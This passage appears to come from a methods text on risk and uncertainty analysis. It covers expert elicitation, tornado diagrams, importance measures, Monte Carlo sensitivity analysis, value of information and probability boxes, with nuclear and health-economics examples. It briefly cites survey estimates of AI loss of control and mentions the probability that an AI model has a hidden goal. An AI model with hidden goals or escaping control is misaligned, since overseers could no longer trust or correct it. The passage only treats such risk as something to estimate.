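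SSHAC rejected a strict version of that last rule because seismologists are used to working with rates and other quantities that nobody observes directly. The Livermore experience suggests that familiarity with such quantities is not enough, since the experts there knew a and b well but gave more sensible ranges when interviewers asked about numbers of earthquakes.

### Elicited estimates of AI risk

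Researchers have begun to elicit inputs for AI risk models, mostly about misuse. For a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 people with strong forecasting records for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the specialists did not expect AI systems to do this before 2030, but tests showed that a model available in April 2025 already had.

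The specialists misjudged the timing, which was the one part of the question that anyone could check, though that error doesn't show that the 1.5% is wrong.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to tie such judgements to measurements. In a 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues showed experts tasks from Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed with a model that could solve them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended the approach to nine types of attack. It used a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the others', and also used language models as simulated experts. It is practical to put hundreds of questions to simulated experts, but if they all come from one model they are likely to share its errors.

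Large surveys cover loss of control, but they lack the training and discussion of a structured elicitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about extreme outcomes. The median answer was 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances in general. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. This inconsistency should make an analyst wary of using either figure as a precise input.

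Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call for structured elicitation with calibration and list scalable, calibrated expert judgement as a research priority. Scale is an obstacle. Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated inputs are hard to get for Bayesian networks, which model how events affect one another's probabilities. An event that depends on four others, each of which either happens or doesn't, needs 16 probabilities, and an expert will struggle to give careful reasons for all of them.

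### Whether to average disagreeing experts

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The average is about 10%. If the developer's limit is 5%, the average is too high to release the model.

The case for averaging is that a manager who has to decide using two numbers will weigh them anyway, probably without writing down how. An explicit average makes the weights visible, and others can change them to see how the result changes. Many procedures, such as comparing mean core damage frequency with an acceptance guideline, also need a single distribution.

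As in the drug example, though, the average hides that the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. Finding out why the experts disagree is worthwhile because resolving the disagreement could change the decision. The average also depends on which experts the organisers invited. Adding four more who share the second expert's view would lower it to about 3%, below the limit, without any new evidence about the model.

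The two approaches are compatible. Livermore's original method produced 55 distributions, one for each pairing of an earthquake expert with a ground-motion expert, and then combined them. SSHAC asks each panel member to document a personal position, even though the final result is a composite. Some analysts report bounds wide enough to cover every expert's figures. If all the figures lead to the same decision, the method of averaging them matters little.

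## Varying inputs one at a time: tornado diagrams and threshold analysis

Once every input has a low, a central and a high value, the simplest way to find out which input affects the result most is to vary one at a time, as in the earlier power-loss example. A tornado diagram shows the results as a bar chart. Each input has a bar that runs from the result at its low value to the result at its high value, and the widest bar is on top.

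### Building the diagram

Suppose a plant loses outside power f times a year and has two emergency generators, A and B. The core is damaged if both generators fail. They can fail independently, with probabilities pA and pB, or together because of a shared fault, with probability c. The plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is then:

CDF = f × (pA × pB + c)

With the invented base values in the table, the CDF is 0.05 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) = 0.000015, or 15 per million reactor-years.

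| Input | Base value | Range | CDF at low end (per million) | CDF at high end (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fault, c | 0.0002 | 0.00005 to 0.001 | 7.5 | 55 |
| Power losses per year, f | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.1 | 6 | 30 |
| Generator A fails, pA | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 | 11.5 | 25 |
| Generator B fails, pB | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 | 11.5 | 25 |

```
CDF per million reactor-years (| marks the base value, 15)

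                  0         10        20        30        40        50
Shared fault (c)          #######|#######################################
Power losses (f)        #########|##############
Generator A (pA)              ###|#########
Generator B (pB)              ###|#########
```

The bar for the shared fault is about twice as wide as the next one, so shared faults are probably the best subject for further study. If the plant's acceptance guideline is 50 per million, the analyst can draw it on the chart as a vertical line. Only the bar for the shared fault crosses that line, so the shared fault is the only input that could change the decision by itself.

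However, the diagram understates the generators' combined effect. They have the two shortest bars, but together they can raise the CDF to 55 per million, as high as the top input, the shared fault, can. Raising either generator's failure probability to 0.03 adds 10 per million to the CDF, while raising both adds 40, because the formula multiplies the two probabilities. Such a joint error is quite likely if the generators are the same model and the analyst estimated both probabilities from the same test records.

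The diagram also understates the range of possible results. The CDF is about 1 per million with every input at its low end and 190 per million with every input at its high end, but no bar goes beyond 55 per million.

### Threshold analysis

In a threshold analysis, the analyst starts from the result at which the decision would change and works back to the input value that produces it. If the limit is 50 per million, the shared-fault probability c reaches it when 0.05 × (0.0001 + c) = 0.00005, which gives c = 0.0009, near the top of its range. Reaching the limit by changing only one of the other inputs would take 0.17 power losses a year or a failure probability of 0.08 for one generator, both well outside their ranges. But if the failure probabilities of both generators rise together, the result reaches the limit when each is 0.028, which is inside the range.

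Each threshold depends on the values of the other inputs. If the plant loses power 0.1 times a year instead of 0.05, the threshold for c drops from 0.0009 to 0.0004.

Threshold analysis is especially useful when nobody can defend a range or a probability distribution, because people only have to judge whether the true value is above or below a threshold. In the earlier example, a drug costs an extra £20,000 and lowers the death rate from 25 to 20 per 100 patient-years during a three-year trial. If the effect lasts T years in total and the death rate then returns to that of the old treatment, the gain is 1 − e^(−0.2T) quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The drug costs less than £35,000 per QALY if the effect lasts more than 4.2 years, and less than £25,000 if it lasts more than 8. The committee therefore has to decide whether the benefit is likely to continue for about one year after the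 trial to meet the first threshold, or about five to meet the second. A clinician may find that easier to judge than how much weight to give each of two survival models.

Drouin and colleagues allow nuclear licensees to argue in a similar way when a credible alternative to an assumption is hard to think of. The licensee works out the failure probability that would change the decision and tries to show that this probability is unreasonably high.

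Thresholds are harder to use when a decision depends on two results. Some guidelines limit both the plant's CDF and the increase a proposed change would cause. An analyst can calculate a threshold for each, but Drouin and colleagues warn that the two results may look acceptable separately but be unacceptable together.

### Importance measures

Nuclear analysts also rank events with importance measures, which they calculate by setting an event's probability to zero or one. The NRC defines the main ones in its glossary of risk terms. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the event never happened. Without shared faults, the example plant's CDF would fall from 15 to 5 per million, so the Fussell-Vesely importance of c is 10/15, or 0.67. For each generator it is 0.33. The three figures add up to more than one because accidents in which both generators fail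 independently count towards the importance of each.

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk rises if the event is certain to happen. With generator A always broken, the CDF is 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.0002), or 510 per million, which is 34 times the base value. The quick test for key assumptions described earlier uses risk achievement worth.

A component can score very low on one measure and very high on the other. Suppose both generators also depend on one fuel valve that sticks once in ten million demands. The valve hardly ever causes an accident, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is only about 0.0003, which suggests that improving it would achieve almost nothing. But a valve that always stuck would disable both generators every time, so its risk achievement worth is over 3,000, and letting it deteriorate could be disastrous.

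NRC guidance on the industry's PRA standard counts an event as significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. The fuel valve qualifies on the second criterion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman. In one scheme the committee described, equipment rated high if it exceeded both 0.005 and 2, or if it exceeded either 0.1 on the first measure or 100 on the second. An item scoring 0.001 and 50 would be significant under the current definition but would not have rated high under that scheme. The committee said nobody knew how such choices related to CDF.

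It also warned that a group of components can be important even if none of its members is. To measure a group's importance, analysts have to change all its members at once and recalculate the whole model, because they cannot get it by adding up the individual scores. Each generator has a risk achievement worth of 34, for example, but if both are certain to fail, the CDF rises by a factor of more than 3,000.

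Neither measure accounts for how uncertain the input is. The Fussell-Vesely importance of c would be 0.67 even if engineers knew its value exactly. Another measure in the NRC's glossary, uncertainty importance, multiplies the effect of a small change in the input by the standard deviation of the input's distribution. The width of a bar in a tornado diagram similarly depends on how strongly the result responds to the input and how far the analyst moves the input.

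### Faults in the ranges

The ranges strongly influence the bars, so a reviewer should check the ranges before interpreting the order of the bars. A common fault is applying the same percentage to every input. *Modelling cost-effectiveness of replacement strategies for ambulance services*, a Malaysian study, varied each of its inputs up and down by 20%, and *The economic burden of brucellosis in Western Iran* did the same with each type of cost.

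Doing this to the example plant changes the order of the bars:

| Input | Width of bar with the original ranges (per million) | Width of bar with ±20% (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault, c | 47.5 | 4 |
| Power losses, f | 24 | 6 |
| Either generator | 13.5 | 2 |

Power losses now come first, and no bar goes above 18 per million. The new widths are proportional to the inputs' shares of the risk, which are 1 for f, 0.67 for c and 0.33 for each generator, so the diagram is now a chart of Fussell-Vesely importance. It does not show which inputs are poorly known, although many readers will assume that it does.

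Ranges can also differ in meaning within one diagram. *Cost-effectiveness of biomarker-directed toripalimab plus chemotherapy for previously untreated extensive-stage small-cell lung-cancer* varied inputs over their 95% confidence intervals where these were available and by 25% either way where they were not. The inputs without an interval may well have the least evidence, and 25% could be much too narrow for them. Ranges based on judgement can be inconsistent too. If one expert gives a range that is 50% likely to contain the true value and another gives a 95% range, the second expert's input will tend to look more important for that reason alone.

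Varying dependent inputs separately causes a different problem. In the plant, it misses the case where both generators are worse than expected, which could easily occur. In other models, it creates combinations that make no sense. *Cost-effectiveness of an integrated lifestyle intervention for obesity in southern Italy* used one quality-of-life score for people with obesity and another for people who had lost weight and kept it off. If the analysts had varied the scores separately, some runs would have given people who kept the weight off a lower score than people with obesity. They instead varied the difference between the scores while holding the overall level constant, and then varied the level while holding the difference constant.

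### How common one-at-a-time analysis is

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed how researchers in 19 fields test their models (*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, 2019). They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the 20 most-cited in each field. Because many articles belonged to more than one field, this left 324 to review. They discarded 44 of these, mostly because the articles contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input.

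Of the remaining 280 papers, 34% varied inputs one at a time and 41% used a global method, which varies several inputs together. In the other 25%, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Engineering had 38 global analyses and 16 one-at-a-time analyses, while medicine had 26 global and 30 one-at-a-time.

Saltelli and colleagues object to one-at-a-time analysis because it leaves most combinations of inputs untested. They picture the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube, with the base values at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

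The untested space matters only if the model behaves differently there. In a linear model, the effect of moving several inputs together is the sum of their separate effects, so one-at-a-time results are enough to predict the output at the corners. Saltelli and colleagues accept that one-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models, but they could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers, and in 61% it was clearly nonlinear. The plant's formula is also nonlinear, because it multiplies inputs together.

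The review's overall figure for bad practice is less certain than these counts. The abstract gives 42% as the share of papers that fail to explore the inputs properly, while the conclusion gives up to 65% as the share that used inadequate methods, or just over 20% if every model of unclear form was linear. The word "false" in the title is also stronger than the evidence supports, because the reviewers classified the methods but did not rerun the models, so they can't say how many papers ranked their inputs wrongly.

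### What the method is still good for

One-at-a-time analysis is popular partly because it is easy to interpret. If the analyst has changed only one input, any change in the result must come from that input. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and also note that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, although they see such crashes as a good way to find errors in the model.

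People who use tornado diagrams mostly defend them as a way to find the inputs that deserve attention. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of High-Risk Groups Tuberculosis Screening in Malaysia* says they are useful for identifying the "key drivers" of a result, and the brucellosis study suggests using them to guide future data collection. This is reasonable if the ranges reflect what people know about each input. If every input is varied by the same 20%, researchers who follow the diagram can end up collecting more data on an input they already know well.

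The method can also settle some questions, as when the quick test for key assumptions shows that an assumption cannot change the decision on its own.

A one-at-a-time analysis can also be persuasive when the result is far from the threshold. *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* measured net monetary benefit, which is the value of the QALYs gained minus the extra cost. At $150,000 per QALY, the net benefit stayed below about minus $800,000 across the full range of every input, even with a 30% cut in the drug's price. A combination of favourable values could in principle reverse that conclusion, but it would have to raise the net benefit by more than about $800,000. The example plant is much closer to its threshold. Its base CDF is 15 per million against a limit of 50, and two generators that are both somewhat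 worse than expected are enough to exceed it.

Health economists often draw a tornado diagram and also run a simulation that varies all the inputs together. Saltelli and colleagues point out that these economists could plot the simulated results against each input in turn. This would rank the inputs over the whole range of combinations without further runs of the model.

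## Varying all inputs together: probabilistic sensitivity analysis

In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the analyst gives every uncertain input a probability distribution and computes the resulting spread of the output. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the model, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. Nuclear analysts call this Monte Carlo propagation. Unlike the bars of a tornado diagram, the results include runs in which several inputs have unfavorable values at once, about as often as the distributions imply.

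The simulation by itself does not show which inputs cause most of the spread. That takes a further calculation.

### Choosing the distributions

A distribution should produce only values that the input could have. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so analysts usually give it a beta distribution, which has the same limits. If 1 patient in 40 had a serious side effect, the analyst could use Beta(1, 39), where 1 is the number of patients with the side effect and 39 is the number without. Its mean is 2.5%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a negative probability in about 15% of the runs.

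Costs cannot normally be negative either, and a few patients have very high costs. The gamma distribution fits because it starts at zero and has a long upper tail. To match a mean cost of £4,000 and a standard deviation of £2,000, the analyst sets the distribution's shape parameter to (4,000/2,000)² = 4 and its scale parameter to 2,000²/4,000 = £1,000.

Analysts usually choose a lognormal distribution for a ratio, such as the death rate on a new drug divided by the death rate on the old one. The logarithm of the ratio then follows a normal distribution. Suppose a trial reports a ratio of 0.8 with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.0. The interval is lopsided, but each end differs from 0.8 by the same factor, 1.25, so it is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Lognormal distributions also suit small failure probabilities that engineers know only to within some factor.

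Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), which advises the government on which medicines to subsidise, recommends similar choices. In *3A.9 Uncertainty analysis* (2016), the committee also allows lognormal distributions for costs and asks analysts to justify any departure from the standard list.

According to the 2009 abstract *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, these recipes are least reliable when data are sparse, which is also when the analysis matters most. For example, if none of the 40 patients had the side effect, taking the beta distribution's two parameters directly from the counts gives Beta(0, 40), which is not a valid distribution. The analyst then has to add a prior, and the choice of prior strongly affects the answer, as it did for the generator that had never failed.

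### Setting correlations

Drawing each input separately can produce runs that contradict the evidence. Suppose the death rate on an old treatment is 25 per 100 patient-years, with a standard deviation of 3, and the ratio of the death rate on a new drug to that rate is estimated from a trial at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The death rate on the new drug is then about 20, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If the analyst draws the two death rates separately, the new drug appears to increase deaths in about 11% of the runs. If the analyst draws the old rate and the ratio and multiplies them, this almost never happens, because the ratio would have to be four standard deviations above its estimate. PBAC prefers drawing the rate and the ratio for this kind of input.

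Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) work through the whole procedure in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, using a deliberately simple model of air pollution. The model estimates how many strokes would be avoided each year if transport emitted half as much fine-particle pollution, in a population that has 18,530 strokes a year. They gave the background level of pollution a lognormal distribution and transport's share of it a beta distribution. Four more parameters describe the curve that relates pollution to strokes. Drawing these separately could have produced a curve that fits no data, so each run used a set of four values from fitting the curve to one plausible version of the data. 95% of the runs gave between 118 and 806 strokes avoided per year.

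### Drawing the samples

Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's distribution into as many equally likely slices as there are runs, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. This covers each entire distribution, including the tails, so it usually needs fewer runs than plain random sampling. Drouin and colleagues recommend it for that reason.

The analyst also has to decide how many runs to do. With plain random sampling, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the standard deviation is 40 per million, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.4 per million, and halving that would take 40,000 runs. PBAC asks for enough runs that the results stay stable when the analyst changes the random-number generator's seed.

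More runs reduce only the error from the simulation. They add no information about the inputs, so a result can have a very small standard error and still be badly wrong.

### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Two pumps of the same model may fail independently, but an analyst who estimates both failure probabilities from the same records will overestimate both or underestimate both. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

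Suppose that the failure probability for this model of pump is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The mean is 0.01, and squaring it suggests that both pumps fail together in 100 of every million demands. But the true figure is either 1 or 361 per million, and the average of these is 181. For any uncertain quantity X:

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

Squaring the mean therefore gives too low an answer unless the analyst knows X exactly.

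When X is very uncertain, ignoring the correlation can make redundant equipment look much safer than the evidence justifies. If X has a lognormal distribution and its logarithm has standard deviation s, the mean of X² is e^(s²) times the square of the mean of X. A 95th percentile ten times the median implies s = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40, which makes the factor about 7.1. If the mean failure probability of each pump is 1 in 1,000, the mean probability that both fail is then 7.1 in a million instead of 1 in a million. With three such pumps, the factor is e^(3s²), or about 360.

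Drouin and colleagues give an example with two motor-operated valves, either of which is enough to keep a system working. Ignoring the correlation understates the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50.

The remedy in a simulation is to group the components whose estimates come from the same data and, in each run, draw one value for the whole group. Plants that collect separate data on different types of valve can use smaller groups, which weakens the effect.

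This correlation differs from the shared faults discussed earlier because it exists even if nothing physical connects the components. Accounting for one does not account for the other, so the model needs to include both.

The correlation can also matter before the simulation starts. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) contains so many combinations of failures that the software drops those with estimated frequencies below a cut-off, for example one in a billion per year. If the combined failure of two identical pumps has an estimated frequency of half the cut-off, the software drops it, even though the factor of 7.1 puts its mean frequency well above the cut-off. Drouin and colleagues expect this problem to be more important for future plants, whose estimated risks are lower.

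The invented plant with two generators shows how large the combined effect of these details can be. Its core damage frequency (CDF), f × (pA × pB + c), was 15 per million reactor-years with every input at its base value. Suppose each input has a lognormal distribution with its base value as the median and the high end of its range as the 95th percentile, which puts the 5th percentile close to the low end.

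The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, and putting the four means into the formula gives a CDF of 26 per million. If the two generators share one uncertain failure probability, the mean CDF is 31 per million, about twice the original figure, and the ranges are essentially the same as before. The standard deviation is 43 per million, larger than the mean, because a few runs give very high results.

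Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to use the mean of each input when calculating a single estimate, because regulators generally compare mean results with acceptance guidelines. An NRC staff paper they cite puts the mean at roughly the 70th to 80th percentile of the results in a typical PRA, so a reader who mistakes it for the median will underestimate how likely lower values are.

### A health example, and what better information is worth

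Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 more than the current one, and the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it adds is uncertain. The health service is willing to pay £25,000 per QALY. The table shows the net benefit in each case, after subtracting the £10,000.

| QALYs gained | Probability | Value of the QALYs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | £5,000 | −£5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | £12,500 | £2,500 |
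| 0.8 | 0.3 | £20,000 | £10,000 |

The mean net benefit is 0.3 × (−£5,000) + 0.4 × £2,500 + 0.3 × £10,000 = £2,500 per patient. The treatment is cost-effective in the second and third cases, so the chance that it is cost-effective is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70%.

If the health service has to decide now, it should fund the treatment, because refusing it has a net benefit of zero. If it could learn the true gain first, it would refuse the treatment in the first case and fund it in the others. The mean net benefit would then be 0.3 × £0 + 0.4 × £2,500 + 0.3 × £10,000 = £4,000. The difference between £4,000 and £2,500 is the expected value of perfect information, £1,500 per patient. In symbols:

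EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

Here NB is the net benefit, E is the average over the uncertain inputs, and max means choosing the best option. In the first term, the health service learns the true values of the inputs before choosing, while in the second it chooses without knowing them. The £1,500 also equals the 30% chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the £5,000 that this decision would lose.

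If the decision affects 10,000 patients, perfect information would be worth £15 million, so the health service should pay no more than that for research on this question. The number of patients is uncertain, and Jackson and colleagues advise varying it too.

Real studies give imperfect information. Suppose a trial has a 50% chance of revealing the low benefit if it is real, and never wrongly indicates a low benefit. It would prevent half of the expected loss, so its value is £750 per patient, or £7.5 million for all 10,000. Health economists call this the expected value of sample information. If the trial costs £2 million, the net gain is £5.5 million, though this ignores any patients treated before the trial reports. An analyst can repeat the calculation for trials of different sizes and choose the size with the largest net gain.

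### Acceptability curves

The 70% in the example applies only at £25,000 per QALY. A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the chance that a treatment is cost-effective against the amount the payer is willing to spend per QALY. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* explains that the height of the curve at each price per QALY is the proportion of simulated results that would be acceptable at that price. The Office of Health Economics' *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* credits the idea to the researcher van Hout, who converted a scatter plot of simulated costs and benefits into a single curve.

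In the example, the treatment costs £12,500 per QALY in the best case, £20,000 in the middle case and £50,000 in the worst. The curve is therefore at 0% below £12,500, 30% between £12,500 and £20,000, 70% between £20,000 and £50,000, and 100% above £50,000.

Curves from real studies are smoother. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support (ECPELLA)*, a 2026 study, includes one based on 10,000 simulations of a treatment that supports circulation in patients in shock after a heart attack. The treatment has about a 20% chance of being cost-effective at €50,000 per QALY and about a 73% chance at €100,000.

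These curves show how often a decision would be wrong but not how much would be lost when it is. Suppose that in the worst case of the example, the treatment loses 0.1 QALYs instead of gaining 0.2. In that case it is more expensive and harmful, so it is not worth funding however much the health service will pay per QALY, and the curve never rises above 70%. The mean net benefit at £25,000 per QALY falls to £250, which is still just enough to justify funding. If the worst case is a loss of 0.8 QALYs, the curve is the same, but the mean net benefit is minus £5,000 and the health service should refuse to fund the treatment.

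Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007) pointed out this weakness in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*. They also noted that the curve stays the same when all costs and benefits are scaled by the same factor. A treatment with a hundredth of the original example's cost and benefits has the same curve, but perfect information about it is worth only £15 per patient. They recommended showing an interval for the net benefit, together with the value of information.

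Al (2013), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves revisited*, argues that many of the curve's supposed faults come from people using it as a decision rule, which it was never meant to be, and that it works well alongside scatter plots and value-of-information analysis. This is a fair defence of presenting the curve with other analyses. But a committee that sees "70%" may well treat it as a test score, ask for 95%, and so reject a treatment that is beneficial on average. Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick (2012), in *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis*, a report of a professional task force on modelling, recommend presenting the expected value of perfect information next to the curve.

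Acceptability curves are even harder to read when there are many options. In *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022) applied nine ways of presenting uncertainty to a comparison of 36 mammography schedules and no screening. At some prices per QALY, the strategy with the highest mean net benefit had less than a 20% chance of being the best. This is less alarming than it looks, because many of the schedules were nearly as good as each other, so the chance of being best was split among them.

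Wolff and colleagues therefore favour including the expected loss, which is the average amount by which an option falls short of the best option in each run. In their example, the expected losses of the best and second-best strategies differed by at most €250. In the invented health example, the expected loss is £1,500 for funding the treatment and £4,000 for refusing it. The lowest expected loss among the options, here £1,500, always equals the expected value of perfect information.

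### Which inputs cause the spread

Variance-based indices, often called Sobol indices, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The first-order index for input Xᵢ is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the model's result. To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, repeats this for other values of Xᵢ, and takes the variance of the averages. If the averages hardly change, Xᵢ explains little of the variance in Y by itself. An index of 0.4 means that learning Xᵢ exactly would reduce the variance of Y by 40% on average.

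If the inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 1. Any shortfall comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

The table gives the results for the example plant with the lognormal distributions described above. In the last column, the two generators share one uncertain failure probability, which counts as a single input.

| | Generators drawn separately | One shared failure probability |
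|---|---|---|
| Mean CDF (per million) | 26 | 31 |
| Standard deviation (per million) | 29 | 43 |
| Index for shared faults, c | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Index for power losses, f | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Index for generator failure | 0.05 each | 0.48 |
| Left over for interactions | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The generators rank last in the tornado diagram, and also in the indices if the analyst draws the two failure probabilities separately. If both estimates come from the same test records, generator failure ranks first and explains almost half of the variance. An analyst who uses a global method therefore still has to know where the estimates came from to get the ranking right.

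The first-order index can understate an input's importance because it leaves out interactions. The index for power losses is only 0.10, but every interaction in this model involves f, because f multiplies everything else. Adding the interactions gives the total index, which is 0.25 for power losses. An analyst who wants to simplify the model by fixing an input at one value should check that its total index is close to zero.

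Variance also gives a lot of weight to extreme results, so for a distribution as lopsided as this plant's, the indices mainly show which input produces the very bad runs. A safety regulator may want to know that, but an analyst interested in typical results might prefer to analyse the logarithm of the CDF, which could rank the inputs differently.

An input can also affect the spread without affecting the decision. Suppose that the extra cost of the treatment in the health example is equally likely to be £8,000 or £12,000, independently of its benefit. The cost then explains about 11% of the variance in net benefit. But the mean net benefit is positive at either cost, so the health service would fund the treatment anyway. The expected value of partial perfect information, which is the value of learning one input exactly, is therefore zero for the cost.

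The two approaches agree when the aim is to estimate a number rather than choose between options. In the air-pollution guide, Jackson and colleagues measure the value of information for this aim by how much it reduces the estimate's variance. The value of learning Xᵢ exactly is then the numerator of its Sobol index. For a risk report that supports a decision to release a product, the partial value of information is more relevant, because it ignores uncertainty that would not change the decision.

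### When there is no evidence for a distribution

The main objection to probabilistic sensitivity analysis is that it makes guessed distributions look like knowledge. The simulation treats a guessed distribution the same way as one fitted to a thousand records, and it produces a mean and a 95% range in both cases. The distribution for the probability that an AI model has a hidden goal would be largely a guess.

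Simulation can even make a result look more precise than the evidence justifies. Suppose a result is the sum of ten inputs, each known only to lie between 0 and 1. The sum could be anything from 0 to 10. If an analyst gives each input a uniform distribution and draws them independently, 95% of the results will lie between about 3.2 and 6.8. The range is narrower only because the analyst assumed that high values of some inputs would tend to offset low values of others.

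A uniform distribution also builds in an assumption, even when it is meant to express ignorance. Suppose a failure probability could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Treating all values as equally likely gives a mean of about 0.005, while treating all orders of magnitude as equally likely gives about 0.0011. If the limit is 0.002, the system fails under the first distribution and passes under the second.

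Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues (2005) responded to criticisms of the method in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment*, after NICE began to require it in England. They start from what a committee needs to know, including how uncertain its decision is and whether more research is worthwhile. They reply that fixing an input amounts to claiming certainty about it. An analyst who sets a drug's long-term benefit at 0.5 QALYs because there is no evidence about it has, in effect, given that value a probability of 100%. A wide distribution may be a guess too, but it reflects the analyst's uncertainty more honestly.

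Under a similar PBAC rule, analysts must never omit an input from the uncertainty analysis for lack of information, and should give it a broad range instead.

The reply works well against someone who uses fixed inputs. It is weaker against someone who gives a range for the input but refuses to say which values within it are more likely, since that person assumes less than someone who uses a fixed value or a distribution. But without probabilities, the analyst cannot calculate a mean or a value of information and can report only bounds.

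Vreman, Geenen and colleagues (2021) debated this point with a critic in *Comment on "Deterministic Sensitivity Analysis Under Ignorance"*. They agreed that analysts should not assume a distribution when they are totally ignorant. But they thought total ignorance was rare in cost-effectiveness models, because some information usually exists and experts can often supply more. They also noted that when the distribution is unknown, the highest and lowest values are probably unknown too. A range can therefore be as arbitrary as a distribution, even though it seems to assume less.

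Distributions on the inputs do not address uncertainty about the model's structure, as PBAC also warns. In the earlier drug example, the cost was £20,000 per QALY if the drug kept working after the trial and £44,000 if it stopped. A simulation that only assumes the drug keeps working will produce results clustered around £20,000, and adding more runs will not account for the possibility that it stops.

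An analyst can check the result by varying the distributions themselves. In the health example, the probability of the worst case was 0.3. If the analyst raises it and keeps the other two cases in the same proportion to each other, the mean net benefit stays positive until the probability reaches about 0.53. This is a threshold analysis applied to a probability. A committee that can't defend 0.3 may still be able to agree that the true probability is below one half.

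## Reporting bounds when no single distribution can be defended

Sometimes an analyst can defend a range for an input but cannot say which values within it are more likely. A uniform distribution does not solve this problem because the result depends on how the analyst expresses the quantity, as it did for the failure probability in the previous section.

Suppose engineers know that a type of valve fails at a constant rate and its mean life is somewhere between 10 and 50 years. A valve has about an 18% chance of failing within five years if every mean life in that range is equally likely, but about a 25% chance if every corresponding failure rate is equally likely.

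Assuming independence can matter even more. In the earlier example of ten inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, this assumption was the main reason 95% of the sums lay between about 3.2 and 6.8. If the inputs are uniform but rise and fall together, 95% of the sums lie between 0.25 and 9.75. An analyst who knows only the ten ranges has no reason to think the inputs are independent.

### Probability boxes

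The alternative is to calculate with the range itself. A cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the probability that a quantity is no higher than that value. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that bound every cumulative distribution consistent with the evidence.

For the valve, the constant failure rate implies an exponential distribution. If the mean life is m years, the chance of failure by year t is:

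P(failure by year t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

The two curves of the p-box come from setting m to 50 and to 10.

| Year | Lowest chance of failure by then (m = 50) | Highest chance of failure by then (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The chance of failure by year 5 is therefore between 0.095 and 0.39, and the p-box gives no reason to prefer any figure in that range over another. An analyst can also start from a probability and read off a range of years. For example, the time by which half the valves have failed is between 7 and 35 years.

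An analyst can build a p-box without knowing the shape of the distribution. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives formulas for several such cases. One formula requires only the minimum, the maximum and the mean. For example, if repairs take between 0 and 100 hours and average 10, the chance that a repair takes more than 50 hours is at most 20%. If more than a fifth of repairs took that long, they alone would push the average above 10. Without more information, the chance could be as low as zero.

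These results are certain only if the ranges are certain. Ferson and colleagues warn that a range has to cover every possible value, which usually makes it wider than the range anyone has observed. Since experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, a p-box built from one expert's range can easily exclude the true distribution.

### Calculating with intervals

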